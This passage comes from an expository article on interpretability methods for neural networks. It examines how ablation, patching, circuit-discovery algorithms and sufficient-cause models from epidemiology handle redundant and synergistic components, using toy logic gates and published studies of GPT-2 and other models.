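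The usual remedy is to average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activations, a method called integrated gradients. Suppose a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The OR's output rises until both reach ½ and then stays flat, while the AND's output is flat until ½ and then rises. Each component gets a score of ½ in both gates. The method recovers the importance that the plain gradient missed, but like Shapley values, it doesn't distinguish between the gates. Many circuit-discovery methods use this kind of averaging, including the one Zhao and colleagues chose.

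Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, DeepLIFT. It compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input, and divides the change in the output among the neurons. In the OR, with a reference of zero, each input again gets ½. But they found that one of DeepLIFT's rules is misleading when the output is min(a, b), another graded AND. The rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, so if a is 1 and b is 0.9, b gets everything although the output needs both. They added another rule for such cases. So two networks that compute the same logic differently can get different scores.

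### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Some researchers have tried to replace the single score with several. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, starts with the largest change in the average outcome that someone could cause by setting a variable. Call this M(a) for one variable and M(a, b) for two together. Then

redundant part = the smaller of M(a) and M(b)

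part unique to a = M(a) − redundant part

synergistic part = M(a, b) − the larger of M(a) and M(b)

Suppose each input is on with probability p. In the OR, setting a makes a difference only if b is off, so M(a) is 1 − p. The redundant part is therefore 1 − p and the synergistic part is p. In the AND, the redundant part is p and the synergistic part is 1 − p. At p = ½ both gates are half redundant and half synergistic, so this decomposition can't distinguish them either.

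When p is close to 1, the OR is almost entirely synergistic and the AND almost entirely redundant. These labels seem backwards because Jansma counts causal power as redundant if changing either variable is enough to change the outcome, and as synergistic if both have to change. An intact network is like the case where p = 1. Stopping the OR takes two ablations, while ablating either component stops the AND, so "redundant" here describes components that have no backup.

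Jansma also applied the method to a version of DistilBERT, a small transformer, that rates the sentiment of a text. The variables were words added to 25 opening phrases such as "this movie is". The effect of "horribly bad" was strongly redundant, because either word signals a negative opinion. The effect of "really bad" was unique to "bad". "Not bad" showed strong positive synergy and some negative redundancy, because the model treats both words as negative when they appear alone. These results match intuition about the phrases, which gives the method some support. But they concern input words, and Jansma mentions the internal computations of language models only as a natural next application.

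The method is also hard to scale. Two variables give four parts, three give 18 and four give 166. Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables.

One variant in the paper recovers Rothman's pies. It starts with every variable off and identifies the minimal groups that turn the outcome on. For an OR, these are the single variables; for an AND, all the variables together; and for an outcome that needs at least two variables, every pair. Applied to a network, it would list the minimal sufficient sets of components. It doesn't reduce the number of experiments, though, because the calculation needs the outcome for every combination of components.

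Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give each component three numbers. They look at the gain from restoring it in different contexts, where a context is the group of other components already intact:

unique = smallest gain in any context

redundant = gain when restored alone − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain when restored alone

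This separates all the simple cases. A member of the OR gets (0, 1, 0), a member of the AND gets (0, 0, 1), a component that is the only cause gets (1, 0, 0), and an irrelevant one gets (0, 0, 0). But with only two components, the ablation and restoration scores together would separate the same four cases.

With more components, the redundant score can miss redundancy. In the six-component network, restoring any one of A to E alone has no effect, so each gets (0, 0, 1), like a member of a simple AND. Yet the network has three sufficient sets and still works after any single ablation. The score misses this redundancy because it detects only components that can replace others on their own, not sets that can replace each other. Aghilar and colleagues also score pairs by searching for the strongest interaction of each sign in any context. This would reveal that A and D can replace each other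 when B and E are intact.

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed score per pair of inputs isn't enough. Their example is an XOR of three inputs. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, although all three inputs affect the output. Others turn the three-way effect into pair scores of +¼ or −¼, which look like synergy or redundancy between two inputs. They present this as an exact failure in one minimal case, not as proof that signed scores always fail.

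They then tested all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The strongest redundancy was between an induction head and a head that detects repeated words, either of which can signal that a name has appeared before. The strongest synergy was between the induction head and the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name.

Restoring one name mover alone lowered the preference for the right name by 0.235, but restoring it in the best context raised the preference by 0.783. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching nearly misses such heads. Their version of patching restores one head while the other nine stay ablated, a test that misses members of an AND. A name mover relies on earlier heads to indicate which name to copy, so we should expect it to do badly without them. Ablating it in the intact model is a different test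 and might well show an effect.

The paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but its figures for the ten heads don't support this. Pairs of name movers had an average synergy of 0.272 and an average redundancy of 0.165. With 26 heads in the analysis, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy, at 0.236 to 0.203. Restoring a head alone now meant that 25 other heads were missing instead of nine, and the score for restoring another name mover alone changed from +0.153 to −0.299. The results therefore depend on which components a researcher includes.

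Researchers also estimate synergy and redundancy by observing a model's activations without intervening. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranked heads this way and then ablated them. Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the output more than ablating heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also did more harm than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. So the observed ranking helps predict the effects of interventions. But mild damage from disturbing the redundant heads doesn't show that they contributed nothing, since the damage would also be mild if the heads could replace one another.

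### Joint ablation and two meanings of redundancy

A cheaper test compares the effect of ablating two components together with the sum of their separate effects. In terms of f,

joint effect − sum of single effects = f(only a) + f(only b) − f(both) − f(neither)

This is the interaction with its sign reversed. The joint effect is 1 in both the OR and the AND, but the single effects add up to 0 in the OR and 2 in the AND. If components are backups for each other, removing them together should do more damage than their separate effects add up to. Gong and colleagues found this when they removed the name movers and their backups from GPT-2 small.

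*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses the word "redundancy" for the opposite result. It compares the effect of ablating attention heads and selected MLP neurons together with the sum of their separate effects, and calls a shortfall redundancy because the two effects overlap. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum. Of the two gates, only the AND gate produces a shortfall. The heads and neurons may lie on one route, so that ablating one group leaves less for ablation of the other to disrupt. "Redundancy" in this sense does not mean that the model can spare either group.

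The overconfidence study found a much larger shortfall. Zhao and colleagues ablated ten components of Qwen2.5-3B by replacing their activations with those from the run with the true answer. The drops in the confidence measure from ablating each component alone add up to about 20.3. Ablating all ten together lowered it by only 8.5, from a starting value of 10.05. The single effects add up to about twice the starting value they are supposed to explain, just as the shares for the parts of a household light add up to more than 100%.

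Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components work as a connected group with shared pathways, not as independent channels. The AND pattern supports this, but the size of the joint effect was also limited. In one of the paper's checks, substituting the true answer throughout the conversation lowered the measure by 8.5 on average. The joint ablation had therefore already produced about the whole shift, and ten single effects averaging 2 each could not have added up to 20. The comparison also gives only a net result, so some of the ten components could still be backups for each other.

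When the researchers ablated the ten components cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, the first few ablations produced the largest drops. They take this as evidence of a small causal core, but the order of ablation could also explain it. If two components are joined by an AND, so that the behaviour needs both, ablating the first causes the whole drop and ablating the second adds nothing. Repeating the experiment from the bottom of the list would show whether the lower-ranked components matter less.

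In an OR, where any one component is enough, the last one removed gets the credit. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses this by suppressing heads cumulatively, choosing at each step the one whose removal does the most further damage. A head can get credit once its backups are gone, even if ablating it alone does nothing. But the search considers only the 30 heads with the largest individual ablation effects, so it may miss a head whose backup completely hides its effect.

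Zhao and colleagues also found several early MLP layers in Llama-3.2-3B that had high gradient-based scores but no effect when ablated individually. They describe these layers as relays, not causal bottlenecks. Removing a relay should stop the signal unless the signal has another route, so this explanation implies some redundancy. Alternatively, they may have found no effect because they replaced activations only at the final position, whereas the two versions of the conversation differ earlier, at the answer. An early MLP layer probably produces almost the same output at the final position in both versions, so swapping the two outputs would change little. Repeating the swap at the answer's position would help show which explanation is right.

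## Can circuit discovery find all the sufficient sets?

To explain how a model performs a task, researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task without the rest. Many searches work with edges, the connections that carry one head or MLP layer's output to another. The goal is a small circuit that is faithful, meaning it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. One sufficient set is enough for this, and adding a second makes the circuit larger but no more faithful, so a search that prefers small circuits leaves the second out.

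In the six-component network described earlier, {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E} each produce the behaviour. The circuit {D,E} is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because it omits three components that can also contribute. The usual test of completeness is to ablate the circuit in the full model. If the behaviour survives, as it does here, another sufficient set must be intact. In a monotone network, a circuit is faithful if it contains a sufficient set and passes this test if it contains a cut set, but it can do both and still omit components that can contribute to the behaviour.

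### Noising and denoising on logic gates

As the OR example from Heimersheim and Nanda showed, denoising finds alternatives that noising one component at a time misses. For an AND, noising either input ends the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect.

They also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that takes both words as input raises the score of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, but denoising any other single part does not, because the neuron depends on both the head's output and the word "Peace". The neuron's clean activation contains the result of every earlier step, so a part can pass a denoising test because it is the last step.

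### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* develops this into a theory of what each search method misses. It sorts the edges entering a component into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately, so losing one weakens the effect without ending it. The paper builds all three gates in a one-layer transformer with two heads. In the ADDER gate, the heads contribute 1 and 1.5, so the output is 2.5 with both heads and 1 or 1.5 with only one. Noising and denoising both detect ADDER edges, because each edge changes the output regardless of the other.

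The paper then works out the fewest edges that a circuit needs from each gate:

| Gate | For the best faithfulness | For the best result on the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all | any one |
| OR | any one | all |
| ADDER | all | all |

For AND and OR gates, the middle column describes a minimal sufficient set and the last column a cut set. The ADDER row assumes a graded measure, which changes when any contribution is lost. If only the model's answer matters, an ADDER may not need all its edges, as in Khemais's example, where any two of three contributions are enough to keep the answer.

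Most discovery methods use noising, and the paper compares three kinds:

| Method | How it chooses edges | AND edges found | OR edges found | ADDER edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | tries removing each edge in turn, and leaves it out if little changes | all | one | all |
| Gradient estimate (EAP) | scores each edge while all the others are intact | all | none | all |
| Learned masks (Edge Pruning) | trains a switch for each edge, with a penalty on circuit size | all | one | all |

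Greedy search finds only one of two OR edges because it doesn't restore edges it has removed. Once it removes the first edge, the second becomes essential, so the search order determines which one remains. With learned masks, this depends on the masks' starting values. Under denoising, the results for AND and OR edges swap.

To remedy this, the paper uses both directions. It labels edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. The labels depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND, so the researchers keep the two circuits about equal in size. But this also makes the numbers of AND and OR edges about equal, so their finding that greedy search yields similar numbers of both is little evidence about the network.

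They checked the labels on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that enter the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this is partly a result of the method, which labels an edge OR only if noising has missed it. A stronger test would be to remove every edge of an OR gate and check whether the damage far exceeds the sum of the effects of removing each edge alone.

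The gates make sense given what the heads do. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output, and ADDER gates contributed most to the output overall.

The combined method also made circuits more complete. Across three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The circuits also varied less between runs. With 1,000-edge circuits for the name task, the combined method led two runs to disagree on an average of 22 fewer edges for ACDC, 5 fewer for EAP and 90 fewer for Edge Pruning. These figures don't show how much disagreement remained.

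However, the paper acknowledges that its circuits are not significantly more faithful than existing ones, except for those found by EAP, which otherwise misses OR gates altogether. This makes their advantage hard to demonstrate. The theory predicts the similar faithfulness, because one edge from each OR gate is enough for a circuit to be faithful. The paper suggests that the extra information could help engineers combine tasks. If one task uses an edge that another task needs removed, they could remove it safely, provided it belongs to an OR gate in the first task.

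The theory covers gates that feed the output directly, but it can fail when whole groups replace one another. A combined greedy search of the six-component network shows this. The search goes from A to F and drops a component if removing it leaves the clean run working and restoring it leaves the corrupted run broken. It drops A first, because D and E keep the clean run working and restoring A alone leaves the corrupted run broken. It keeps B and C, because each would produce the behaviour together with A, which the corrupted run now contains. It keeps D and E because the clean run, now without A, needs both. Finally, it drops F. The resulting circuit, {B,C,D,E}, is faithful, and ablating it ends the behaviour, but it lacks A, which belongs to two of the three sufficient sets.

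The omission violates Wang and colleagues' original definition of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any knockout applied to both. Ablating D breaks this circuit but not the full model, which still has A and B. But there are far too many possible knockouts to try them all, and a small sample can be unreliable, so many researchers use the removal test instead.

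### Different circuits for one task

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards of circuit research guarantee a unique explanation. They trained networks small enough to test every circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed the XOR of two inputs, and 85 of its circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit, so identifying the neurons in a circuit doesn't determine which algorithm they carry out.

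As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one interpretation.

These counts overstate the number of alternative pathways, because a working circuit often still works with an irrelevant neuron added. In the six-component network, 34 of the 64 possible groups produce the behaviour, but only three are minimal. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss a different explanation. They also question whether an explanation always needs to be unique. One that helps people predict or control a network may serve their purpose even if others exist.

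Language models also have very different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that work with every other edge set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing edges from circuits they had already found. On the name task they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. On the other benchmark tasks, the index for such pairs ranged from 0.051 to 0.11.

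The circuits share few edges, but those edges may be important. Removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between the two names. If the network is monotone, every other sufficient set, including the other circuit, must share at least one edge with the removed circuit, because a set that shared none would still be intact after the removal.

Twenty searches with the overlap penalty produced circuits averaging 929 edges, and 11 edges appeared in all of them. Random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all twenty, and the 11 edges reached over 90% accuracy on their own. Both facts count against Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the searches do not converge on a common core. Three of the 11 edges reached 86.7% on their own. They form a path from the input through the first MLP layer to head 7 of layer 10, and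 from there to the output.

Chen and colleagues then removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model in every combination:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy on the name task |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, as the paper says. For each of the three edges, there must be a sufficient set that excludes it, even though all twenty circuits contained all three. An edge can therefore appear in every circuit that a search finds without being necessary. But the core still matters, because each pair of its edges is a cut set. When the researchers banned all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task.

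They did find accurate circuits without the core when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. This implies that monotonicity fails. The model without the core scores 31.2% over both orders, so it scores no more than that on at least one of them. Yet a small circuit made only of the remaining edges does well on that order, so restoring the rest of those edges must destroy the behaviour.

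The three-edge circuit may also work by a method that the intact model doesn't use. Wang and colleagues identified head 7 of layer 10 as a negative name mover, a head that normally lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the circuit, the head receives information about what to copy but not about where to attend, so it probably attends to every position about equally. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the right name's once, leaving the right name ahead. If so, the circuit is sufficient when isolated, but we can learn little from it about how the intact model finds the name.

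This is also a reason to doubt the paper's claim that its alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation. A circuit that can do the task when everything else is set to zero may not have been doing it beforehand.

Some differences between circuits come from the search itself. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with one threshold and changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run and 608 appeared in at least one. With EAP, changing only the names in the prompts produced different circuits. With Edge Pruning, defining the behaviour more strictly reduced the disagreement. The lowest similarity index between two circuits was 0.064 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens.

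Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn against treating different edges as evidence of different mechanisms. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a single task, copying a token from earlier in a random sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, yet edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

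They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same method found a functional difference in these models, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. But their tests on Pythia could have missed specialisation at particular positions in the text or in features within a component.

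Prompts that differ more can give a different result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on variants of the same task. Each circuit was faithful on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Circuits failing to transfer is better evidence of different mechanisms than low overlap is, because alternative circuits for one mechanism should work on the same prompts.

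### Circuits that work whatever else is on

The circuits above mostly have to work against one background, in which everything else is ablated. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, led by Goodfire, applies the stricter standard mentioned earlier, that a set should work whichever other parts are present. Its parts are pieces of the model's weights, not heads or neurons. The method approximates each weight matrix as a sum

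W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + ...

in which each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction in its output.

A separate network estimates the importance g of each piece, from 0 to 1, at each position in a text. The method multiplies each piece by a mask between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays fully on, while a piece with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere between. Training adjusts the pieces and their importance scores so that the output stays close to the original model's while as few pieces as possible count as important. Some masks are random, and others are adversarial, chosen by an optimiser to damage the output as much as possible.

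If the output must stay the same when other pieces are switched back on, a decomposition can't just use a separate piece for each training text and switch off the rest. Such a decomposition would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about how the model works. The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations, because the pieces that matter for two texts should still reproduce the model's outputs on both when they are on together.

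The requirement also extends VanderWeele and Richardson's definition of a sufficient cause to partial ablations. Suppose two pieces cancel each other, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it. A circuit could omit both and still pass an ordinary keep-only test. Under the stricter test, both count as important, because a mask could remove just one.

But the method doesn't list all the sufficient causes. If either of two pieces is enough, marking one as important satisfies the requirement, and the preference for fewer pieces discourages marking the other. The paper describes a piece with g = 1 as one that can't be removed without changing the output. Neither piece fits that description, since either can be removed if the other stays, but marking both as unimportant would let a mask remove them together. So when pieces are redundant, "important" can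 mean only that a piece belongs to the chosen sufficient set.

The choice of parts can also change how much redundancy there is. The paper's attention pieces typically span several heads in a layer. If two heads do the same job, one piece might cover both, and what looked like an OR between heads would become a single part.

In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each position. Random masks raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, the original model's loss after 27% of its training compute. Adversarial masks did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces destroys the output, so the important pieces are not sufficient causes in the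 strict sense.

The researchers want decompositions to be more robust but don't think they should be completely robust, because an adversary can exploit small amounts of noise in circuits that are hardly in use. They suggest a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform. This is a reasonable standard for editing a model, but it makes sufficiency depend on a chosen range of backgrounds.

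### The cost of searching

A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible subsets, so each extra component doubles the number to test. Yavuz tested every subset of 12 neurons, which would take about four seconds at 1,000 tests per second. At the same rate, 30 neurons would take 12 days and 40 would take 35 years. The graph of GPT-2 small that Chen and colleagues used has about 32,500 edges, so the number of possible subsets has almost 10,000 digits.

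Hadad and colleagues compare faster searches by the kind of minimal circuit they produce. Their toy XOR network, in which node 1 alone gives the right output and node 6 is always 0, can illustrate the differences:

| Example | In what sense it is minimal | Cost of finding such a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| {1,6} | removing at least one of its members breaks it | about log n tests, by binary search |
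| {1,2,3} | removing any single member breaks it | up to about n² tests, by repeated greedy passes |
| {2,4} | removing any one or more members breaks it | n tests in one greedy pass, if the network is monotone |
| {1} | no working circuit is smaller | up to 2ⁿ tests, though cut sets can shorten the search |

The circuit {1,2,3} looks minimal when a researcher removes one node at a time, but removing nodes 2 and 3 together leaves node 1, which is sufficient on its own. The set {2,4} is also a minimal sufficient set, but a search for the smallest circuit would discard it in favour of {1}.

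Each of these searches returns one circuit. To look for others, researchers can change the search order or the random seed, penalise overlap, or ban components they have already found, but none of these methods shows whether they have found every circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This identifies the stable part of a circuit, but it can remove the alternatives, since each edge of a three-way OR may appear in only a third of runs.

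For monotone networks, the relation between circuits and cut sets provides a way to check whether a list of circuits is complete. The test is to ablate one component from every circuit on the list simultaneously. If the behaviour survives, the list is missing a circuit, and a greedy search of the remaining components will find one. If the behaviour stops for every possible choice of components, the list is complete.

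Suppose a researcher studying the six-component network has found only {A,B} and {D,E}. Ablating B and D leaves the behaviour intact, which leads the researcher to {A,C}. The minimal ablations that disable all three sets are {A,D}, {A,E}, {B,C,D} and {B,C,E}. Each of these ends the behaviour, so there is no fourth set.

The check is practical for small sets. If Oskin's search finds two separate six-member sets for a prediction, 36 paired ablations show whether there is a third. Two separate circuits of 1,000 edges each would need a million paired ablations. There may also be too many circuits to list, as in the illustration where any 15 of 21 heads were enough.

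### What a circuit paper should report

To claim it has found "a circuit", a paper needs to show that a group of components preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and that random groups of the same size do not. The result depends on the replacement values, the prompts and the measure of behaviour, so the paper should state all three. It should also say what kind of minimality the search guarantees. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test only whether a circuit is sufficient, not whether it is the smallest.

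A test of a circuit should keep only the circuit's edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Controls should also match the claim. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating a circuit made of whole components harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the circuit's own task. A paper that claims a task-specific circuit should therefore also test other tasks. Yavuz recommends replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other questions, and reporting the model's original margin, because a small margin makes an answer easy to flip.

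Calling a result "the circuit" implies that it is the only one, and agreement between repeated searches is only weak evidence for that. In a monotone network, a much better test is to ablate each member of the circuit separately in the intact model. If each ablation ends the behaviour, every sufficient set contains all the members, so a faithful circuit made of them is the only minimal one. If the behaviour survives any of these ablations, another circuit exists and the paper should say "a circuit". It can still call a component necessary if ablating that component alone ends the behaviour. Ablating the whole circuit at once can't establish uniqueness, since {B,C,D,E} passed that test in the six-component network.

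A paper that claims to have found "every circuit" needs either an exhaustive search or a completed check of its list, along with evidence that the network is monotone for that behaviour. If it searched only a selected group of components, as Yavuz did, its claim should be limited to that group. Neither method is currently feasible for circuits with hundreds of edges. A realistic alternative is to report the number of searches, what varied between them, how much the circuits overlapped and whether the last few searches still found new ones.

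## Is this the right theory of causation for neural networks?

In a list of sufficient sets, every component is either intact or ablated, and every behaviour is either present or absent. Neural networks compute with continuous quantities, many of which add up, so a theory designed for diseases might fit them badly. Philosophers and computer scientists have also developed competing accounts of causation that deal with overdetermination and preemption, and interpretability researchers already use some of them.

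### Contributions by degree

Mueller argues that ablations miss redundant causes, then considers an objection. The argument relies on events that either happen or don't, such as a bottle breaking, but a component of a network can have an effect of any size. By 2000, the philosopher David Lewis had already broadened his account of causation to include influence on how an event happens as well as whether it happens.

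Mueller replies that measuring continuous effects can also miss a cause. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both excite a third neuron that predicts country names. If either alone is enough to push the third neuron close to its maximum, removing one barely changes the third neuron's activation. Mueller adds that researchers who measure continuous effects usually then set a threshold and leave every component below it out of the circuit, so they end up with a binary classification anyway.

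Researchers apply thresholds to the size of each component's effect, but the sufficient-cause model needs a threshold on the output. An output threshold is easier to defend, because a model outputs one token or another, and either refuses a request or doesn't. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* defends thresholds in a similar way. A loan applicant probably cares less about why a credit score has its exact value than about why it is below 700.

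Still, the choice of threshold matters a great deal if the components' contributions are additive. Suppose components a, b and c add 3, 2 and 1 to an answer's margin, and the behaviour counts as present if the margin exceeds some threshold.

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Necessary components |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | {a,b,c} | a, b, c |
| 4.5 | {a,b} | a, b |
| 3.5 | {a,b}, {a,c} | a |
| 2.5 | {a}, {b,c} | none |
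| 1.5 | {a}, {b} | none |
| 0.5 | {a}, {b}, {c} | none |

The same network is an AND at the top of the table and an OR at the bottom. Component c always adds 1, yet it belongs to no sufficient set at thresholds of 4.5 and 1.5. The three contributions describe a network like this, or a single ADDER gate, better than any of the lists of sufficient sets. Sufficient sets become more useful when a component's contribution depends on which others are intact, because fixed contributions then can't predict what an ablation will do.

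Sufficiency can also be a matter of degree. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* defines a condition's probability of sufficiency as how often the outcome occurs when the condition holds, and its probability of necessity as how often the condition holds when the outcome occurs. A researcher chooses a required probability, such as 80%, and looks for the smallest conditions that reach it.

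If each component in the six-component network with sufficient sets {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E} is intact at random half the time, the behaviour occurs in 53% of all cases and 81% of cases where A is intact. A alone would therefore meet an 80% standard. The sets {A,B} and {D,E} together cover 28 of the 34 combinations that produce the behaviour, so their joint probability of necessity is 82%. Such probabilities also suit models that choose tokens at random, where no set of components guarantees a particular token.

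### Components that oppose the answer

The algebra of sufficient sets and cut sets assumes that restoring a component never destroys the behaviour. Networks sometimes violate this assumption, and Oskin's measurements of eighteen models showed that opposing contributions are common.

Rothman's model does not itself need the assumption. Suppose head a supports the right answer, head n opposes it strongly enough to win, and head s cancels n. The answer is right when

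a and (s or not-n)

There are two pies, one containing a and s, and the other containing a and the absence of n. VanderWeele and Richardson's formal version allows an absence to be a component cause. Ablating s in the intact network loses the answer, while keeping only a preserves it. Both results follow from the two pies, though they would look contradictory if sufficient sets could contain only intact heads.

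If a pie can require a component to be absent, the list of pies may no longer be unique. The search also becomes larger, because each component can be present, absent or irrelevant in a pie. A network can still have sufficient causes when monotonicity fails, but the shortcuts that make sufficient sets easy to find become unreliable, and a keep-only experiment can't be taken as proof of a sufficient cause.

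### What to remove, and what replaces it

Sufficient sets also depend on the values that replace the ablated components. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a similar problem in medicine, where the effect of removing a disease depends on how it is removed. A lifelong heavy smoker dies of lung cancer at 54, and a researcher asks how long he would have lived if the cancer had not killed him. If he had never smoked, he might have lived much longer, because his risk of heart disease would have been lower too, whereas curing the cancer with chemotherapy would have left his other risks the same.

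Ablation has the same ambiguity under any theory that compares what happened with what would have happened. The sufficient-cause model can make the dependence on the replacement value explicit by including that value in the condition. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (Lee, 2017) lets each exposure have any number of levels. A head could then have three: intact, replaced by zero, or replaced by its mean. This again makes the list longer, because two such heads give 16 kinds of pie, compared with nine if each head has only two levels.

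A more serious difficulty is that the choice of units can make redundancy appear or disappear. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some MLP units compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating it changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats.

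Oskin then removed the direction that represents this distinction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that carries it. The loss rose 148 times as much as when Oskin removed a random direction. For a direction that represents sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature and recommends ablating directions instead of units in redundant networks.

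The direction results support this, but the tiny effect of the single unit is weaker evidence than it looks. The first layer has 768 such units, and removing them all raises the loss by 2.23 nats. If they contributed equally and with no redundancy, removing one would raise the loss by only about 0.003 nats. The ratios are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the layer normally writes along a random direction.

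If many units carry the feature, the units are redundant, but the direction may still be necessary. Similarly, in a town with two wells contaminated with cholera, neither well is a necessary cause of the disease, but contaminated water is.

A poor choice of units can also leave a list of sufficient sets incomplete. In an example from *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs*, A occurs when B occurs or when C and E both do, and D occurs when E and F both do. A researcher who considers only B, C and D will find two minimal sufficient sets, {B} and {C,D}. But A can also occur when C and E are present without B or F, which neither set covers. Every claim about sufficient sets therefore depends on which components are considered, so a paper should list them. Mueller makes the same recommendation for causal claims about networks in general.

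### Nine kinds of pie and four risks

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls Rothman's model more useful for concepts than for inference because several sets of mechanisms often fit the same effect. Lee counts the possibilities for a disease with two risk factors, each either present or absent. One kind of pie involves neither factor, four involve the presence or absence of a single factor, and four involve a particular combination of both. That makes nine unknown quantities, one for each kind of pie, and a study can't work them all out because it can measure only four risks, one for each combination of the factors.

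If neither factor ever prevents the disease, no pie contains the absence of a factor and only four kinds of pie remain. Lee considers the model identifiable in that case, meaning the data determine its parameters. But this also requires an assumption about how often two pies are complete in the same person. In Rothman and Greenland's example of smoking, drinking and cancer, the four rates did not determine whether either habit alone would have been enough in some cases.

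Epidemiologists can still test whether two factors ever act in the same pie. VanderWeele and Robins called such joint action a sufficient-cause interaction, and VanderWeele and Richardson extended their tests to any number of factors. An interaction requires that every list of pies that fits the outcomes include a pie containing both factors, so the result doesn't depend on which list is chosen.

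The test for two factors compares the risk with both exposures to the sum of the risks with each one alone. If the risk with both is greater, some people must fall ill only with both, because the sum already covers everyone who would fall ill with just one. In the smoking example, 12 − 3 − 4 = 5, so at least 5 of the 12 cases needed both habits. This holds even if smoking or drinking prevents cancer in some people, which earlier tests had to assume never happens.

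The size of an interaction is harder to establish. Lee derives upper and lower bounds on that size and applies them to a study of high blood pressure in 4,897 people. Among those who were both overweight and at least 40 years old, 27.2% had high blood pressure. The share of this group who completed a pie containing both factors could be between 4.1% and 27.2%, and the lower bound was not significantly above zero.

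Even these bounds assume "no redundancy", meaning that no two kinds of pie are completed in the same very short interval. This assumption may be reasonable for diseases that develop over years. For a network, it would exclude the problem being studied, because all the sufficient sets can be complete in a single run.

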